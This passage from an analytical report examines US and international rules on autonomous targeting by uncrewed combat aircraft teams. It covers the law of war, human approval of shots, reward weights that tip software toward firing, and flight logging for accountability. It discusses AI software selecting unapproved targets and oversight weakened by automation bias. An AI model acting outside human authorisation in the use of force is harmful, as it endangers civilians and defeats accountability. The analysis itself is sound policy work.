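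The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The system still counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, although its software may track them, rank them and time the shot.

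A battle manager can fall into either category, depending on its orders:

| Order to the team | Who selects the targets | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| "Fire at contact 7" | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
| "Attack contacts 7, 8 and 9" | The operator, though the software decides which aircraft attacks which contact | Semi-autonomous |
| "Attack any hostile fighter that enters this area in the next ten minutes" | The software | Autonomous |
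| The same order, with a pilot who can veto each shot | The software | Autonomous, but supervised |

A team can therefore reassign targets by itself and remain semi-autonomous, as long as it only redistributes contacts 7, 8 and 9 among its aircraft. If it replaces contact 9 with contact 10, which nobody approved, it has selected a target. Someone could argue, however, that "hostile fighters in this area" is itself a specific group, which would make almost any battle manager semi-autonomous.

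Both kinds of system must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify what levels are appropriate. CSIS's analysis of the previous version, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, noted that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 revision added ethical principles and a flowchart of the approval process but still didn't ban any weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

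Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and some supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles, provided their targets are equipment. A CCA team that fired only to defend itself might qualify as defending deployed uncrewed vehicles, but it isn't obvious that a crewed fighter counts as equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

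The 2023 text still seems to be in force. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons (Formosa Deportiva, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

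For the CCA, officials have promised more than the directive requires. The Air Force says that only a human operator may decide to fire. A Pentagon official also told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same article describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The two are compatible because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is about the future. But this means human approval of CCA shots is a policy that officials could change, perhaps with little more than a software update.

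Suppliers have less say. In 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

### Whether approving a goal approves each attack

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties to a conflict may fight, places its duties on people. A person has to judge whether an attack is lawful, which is harder if they approve only a goal, such as clearing an area of enemy aircraft.

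In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, argues that each selection and engagement of a target by an autonomous weapon is a separate attack, and that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the person must judge at activation every strike that might follow, anywhere in the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on where an attack begins and ends.

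On this interpretation, a pilot who approves a goal hasn't examined each target but is still responsible for each attack. The approval can be lawful only if the pilot can foresee the possible attacks well enough to judge them, which depends on the size of the area and the duration of the order. Suppose a civilian flight crosses the area every five minutes and the software mistakes one in 100 for an enemy. Two flights cross in ten minutes, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 2 percent. In two hours, 24 flights cross, and the chance is:

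1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21, or 21 percent

A pilot might reasonably give the order "clear this area" for ten minutes but not for two hours. This is why the ICRC wants binding limits on duration, area and the number of attacks.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Air combat is one of the easier settings in which to apply it. A truck that carries soldiers in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon, but the ICRC counts fighter jets among the objects that are military by nature, so a pilot can expect an enemy fighter to still be a lawful target ten minutes after identifying it.

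The software must still establish that the contact is a fighter and that it belongs to the enemy. Several countries in a region may fly the same type, and a neutral country's F-16 isn't a target. Passing an approved attack to another aircraft can also put the wrong target at risk. Suppose aircraft 1 identifies contact 7 at close range, the pilot approves an attack, and the team passes the job to aircraft 2. If contact 7 crosses paths with an airliner and aircraft 2's software swaps their labels, aircraft 2 has approval to attack "contact 7" but is following the airliner. The team should therefore pass on the evidence for an identification along with the target's number, and ask for approval again if it loses track of the contact.

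Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Whether an attack is proportionate can change while the team is reassigning targets. An opponent flying at 300 metres a second covers 27 kilometres in 90 seconds, which could take it from open sea to above a town. The reward functions compared earlier contained no term for harm to civilians, so training on them would give a team no incentive to wait until the opponent was back over water. A map of no-fire areas would help, but it would also rule out some lawful attacks.

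The military advantage can disappear too. If a team is clearing a route for bombers, each enemy fighter it destroys helps the bombers get through. The ICRC accepts that commanders may take a wider operation into account when strikes are really part of it. But if the bombers turn back, that advantage is gone, and software still set to the original goal may keep attacking.

The law also requires precautions, such as doing everything feasible to verify a target and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC argues that a commander can't skip a precaution because the chosen weapon doesn't allow it. If another feasible weapon would let a person intervene and reduce the danger to civilians, the commander may have to use that one. For a CCA team with a working link, this is a strong reason to ask the pilot before firing. A command to stop must reach whichever aircraft now has the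 task, not just the one first assigned to it.

The ICRC's most far-reaching claim is that complex swarms with emergent behaviour, if they rely on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because a commander could predict their effects only as probabilities. The law prohibits such weapons altogether. The ICRC's claim seems too broad for air combat. Commanders also know only the probability that an ordinary missile will hit, and a learned team may manoeuvre unpredictably but still be predictable in what it attacks. If separate software restricts the team's fire to three contacts that a pilot has selected, it would probably not be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's own definition. If the team can choose any contact in a large area, the objection is much stronger, especially since nobody has published tests of how learned teams treat civilian aircraft.

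### Weapons reviews for software that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its own policy requires legal reviews. According to the ICRC, reviewers must be able to understand and predict how an autonomous weapon works, and must review it again after any change that affects how it selects or attacks targets.

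This second requirement conflicts with the rapid updates that the Air Force wants for CCA software. If a vendor changes the target-selection software every two weeks and each legal review takes three months, the vendor will have produced six more versions by the time lawyers clear one. Reviewers could save time by separating the software that determines what the team may attack from the software that determines how it flies. Updates to the flight software might then need only a check that they leave the limits on attacks intact.

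Legal reviews of weapons are under pressure to get shorter. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that reviews of counter-drone weapons take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The order doesn't cover CCAs. A ten-day limit for them would help with frequent updates, but it would leave very little time to review a team that could meet opponents in tens of thousands of combinations of circumstances.

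### The UN talks after November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but the parties instructed a group of government experts to develop an "instrument" within two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

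Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press).

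The ICRC regretted the outcome, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" that left a binding treaty possible. Three days later, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July version of the experts' draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. It would also require human judgement and control, realistic testing, and systems whose operation is predictable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that limits the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts included this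 limit on targets, but the July version does not.

Neither addition would necessarily stop a battle manager from attacking enemy fighters, which are military by nature. Although a crewed fighter has a person inside, the software recognises an aircraft. The requirements for predictability and explanation would be harder to meet with a team whose behaviour is learned than with the Tactical Battle Manager (TBM), whose decisions are easier to trace.

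Countries also disagree about what "control" means. In March, the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that this wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Under Türkiye's reading, a pilot who approves a goal and then stops watching might still exercise enough control. Campaigners use the stricter phrase "meaningful human control", which usually means that a person understands the weapon and the situation, and has the time and means to change what the weapon attacks.

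### Arguments for delegating the decision

Software doesn't become tired or frightened, and it can apply the same test to the fiftieth contact as to the first. If crews misidentify two contacts in 1,000 and software misidentifies one, delegation could save lives. However, software is faster and may make more decisions, and if it makes 5,000 where crews would make 1,000, it makes five errors to their two. Every aircraft with the same program may also repeat the same error, whereas pilots make different ones. But engineers can correct a shared fault across the whole fleet, which nobody can do with pilots. The case for delegation depends on accuracy that no published system has yet shown. The best recognisers described earlier were wrong several times in 100, mostly on synthetic data.

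If a CCA may never fire without live approval, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. The pilot could reduce this problem by approving particular targets in advance, and an aircraft without an approved target can still act as a sensor or decoy, or leave. But a list of targets goes out of date quickly, and the pilot may have to face a new opponent without the team's help. A narrow compromise would let the team, while the link is down, fire only at aircraft that have already fired on it or on the fighter it protects. Wider permission would let an enemy remove human supervision by jamming the link whenever it wanted to, including when an airliner was nearby.

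### Arguments against

Human approval can become a formality. A working paper from the UN talks, CCW (2019), lists three problems with having a person supervise an autonomous weapon: automation bias (a tendency to accept what a machine proposes), poor awareness of the situation, and a "moral buffer" that makes people feel less responsible. The evidence on workload and trust suggests the first two are real risks for a busy pilot. Commanders could plant bad proposals in exercises to measure how often pilots approve them. If a pilot approves nine out of ten, the approval step provides little protection.

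Relying on a hurried approval to keep a named person accountable may put the blame on the person who had the least chance of preventing the error. A pilot with two seconds to decide and no independent view of the target has very little control over the result, even if the log records the pilot's approval.

Escalation could begin without anyone deciding to attack. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed border with teams that use a rule like the TBM's, which labels an aircraft as attacking if it is fast, high and facing its supposed target. One aircraft turns towards the other side to get a better radar view. The other team's software labels it an attacker and turns an aircraft to face it, and the first team's software then labels that aircraft an attacker too. If the two aircraft were 60 kilometres apart and each flying at 300 metres a second, they would meet in 100 seconds, leaving commanders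 little time to discover that neither side intended to fight.

A rule against firing first would prevent much of this danger, and software might follow it more reliably than a pilot who fears for their life. But at long range the side that fires second may lose, so an air force might relax the rule as a crisis worsens, just when the danger of a mistake is greatest. Each country would find some of these loops by testing its software against itself, but neither can test against the other's actual program.

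The objection about responsibility is that an error may have many causes and no clear culprit. Existing law imposes duties on states and individuals, not machines. ThePrint reports that some participants in the UN talks think new rules are needed to close the resulting gaps. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

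A country is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces, whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Armed forces also already divide responsibility for failures of complex weapons, such as a missile with a manufacturing fault. But compensation from a country doesn't identify the person who made the mistake or give the next engineer much reason to be careful. The gap is therefore mainly in individual responsibility, and it is widest when the decisive choice was a number that someone set long before the flight.

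### Who answers for a number set months earlier

In the earlier example of an unidentified contact, waiting for a better look lowered the chance of shooting down an airliner by 0.009 but raised the chance of losing the uncrewed aircraft by 0.1. Suppose engineers set the penalty for shooting down an airliner at 50 and the penalty for losing the uncrewed aircraft at 3. Months later, the force is running short of aircraft, so someone raises the second penalty to 10.

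| Penalty for losing the aircraft | Expected penalty that waiting avoids | Expected penalty that waiting adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 × 0.009 = 0.45 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.30 | Wait |
| 10 | 50 × 0.009 = 0.45 | 10 × 0.1 = 1.00 | Fire |

The engineer who raised the penalty for losing the team's own aircraft may have thought only about preserving them, and nobody changed the penalty for hitting an airliner. If the team then shoots down an airliner, several people could share responsibility. The engineer should have tested what else the change affected. The official who released the update should have required those tests, and the commander should not have sent the team into civilian airspace if the tests had shown this risk. Criminal liability usually requires something worse than an honest oversight, such as intent or recklessness, so it may be that none of them committed a crime.

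The best remedy is probably to treat such a number as a standing order. Someone with command authority would sign it, along with a plain description of its effects, such as "at this setting, the team will fire without waiting for a second look". The commander would then know what they were accepting, and the engineer would answer for the accuracy of the description.

Responsibility is easier to assign with the TBM, because its goal priorities appear in a briefing that a commander can read and change before take-off. If the briefing ranks destroying a certain aircraft above protecting a teammate, the person who approved that ranking can answer for it. With a learned team, a commander can't see the effect of a weight by inspecting the network, so any signed description of the team's behaviour would have to come from tests.

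### What an investigator would need

An investigator would first need to know exactly which software was aboard, with its weights, goal priorities and limits, and who approved each of them. The Pentagon has begun to require some of this information. Under a rule that took effect in September 2026, teams that use AI to write software must record the models, versions and significant datasets used, and developers remain fully accountable for the code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule does not cover how a weapon chooses its targets.

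The flight log would have to cover the decision itself:

- what each aircraft's sensors detected, and which messages it received or missed
- how the software classified each contact, and how confident it was
- which targets and plans it considered, and how it scored them
- what the pilot's display showed, and when the pilot approved, refused or failed to answer
- any command that the safety monitor rejected

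The times matter as much as the contents. If the display showed a proposal for only 1.5 seconds before the pilot approved it, an investigator would have reason to ask whether the pilot had time to check anything.

With these records, the investigator could replay the decision and change one thing at a time. For a planner, the investigator might restore the old penalty of 3 and see whether the software still fired. A learned policy that picks actions at random needs many replays. If the current version fires in 900 of 1,000 replays and a version trained with the old weight fires in 40, the weight probably mattered. But two training runs can differ by chance, so the investigator should compare several versions trained with each weight. This requires the developer to keep the training set-up as well as the finished policy.

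Investigating errors is harder in combat. If an aircraft is shot down, its log may be lost, and a jammed link prevents it from sending a copy. Each aircraft could send short summaries to its teammates whenever a link is available, although every transmission gives an opponent a chance to locate it. The records will probably be secret because they would help an enemy find weaknesses in the software. If only the force that fired the missile can read them, outsiders will have to take its explanation largely on trust. A permanent group of investigators with security clearance, from outside the unit and the vendor, could examine the records without publishing them.
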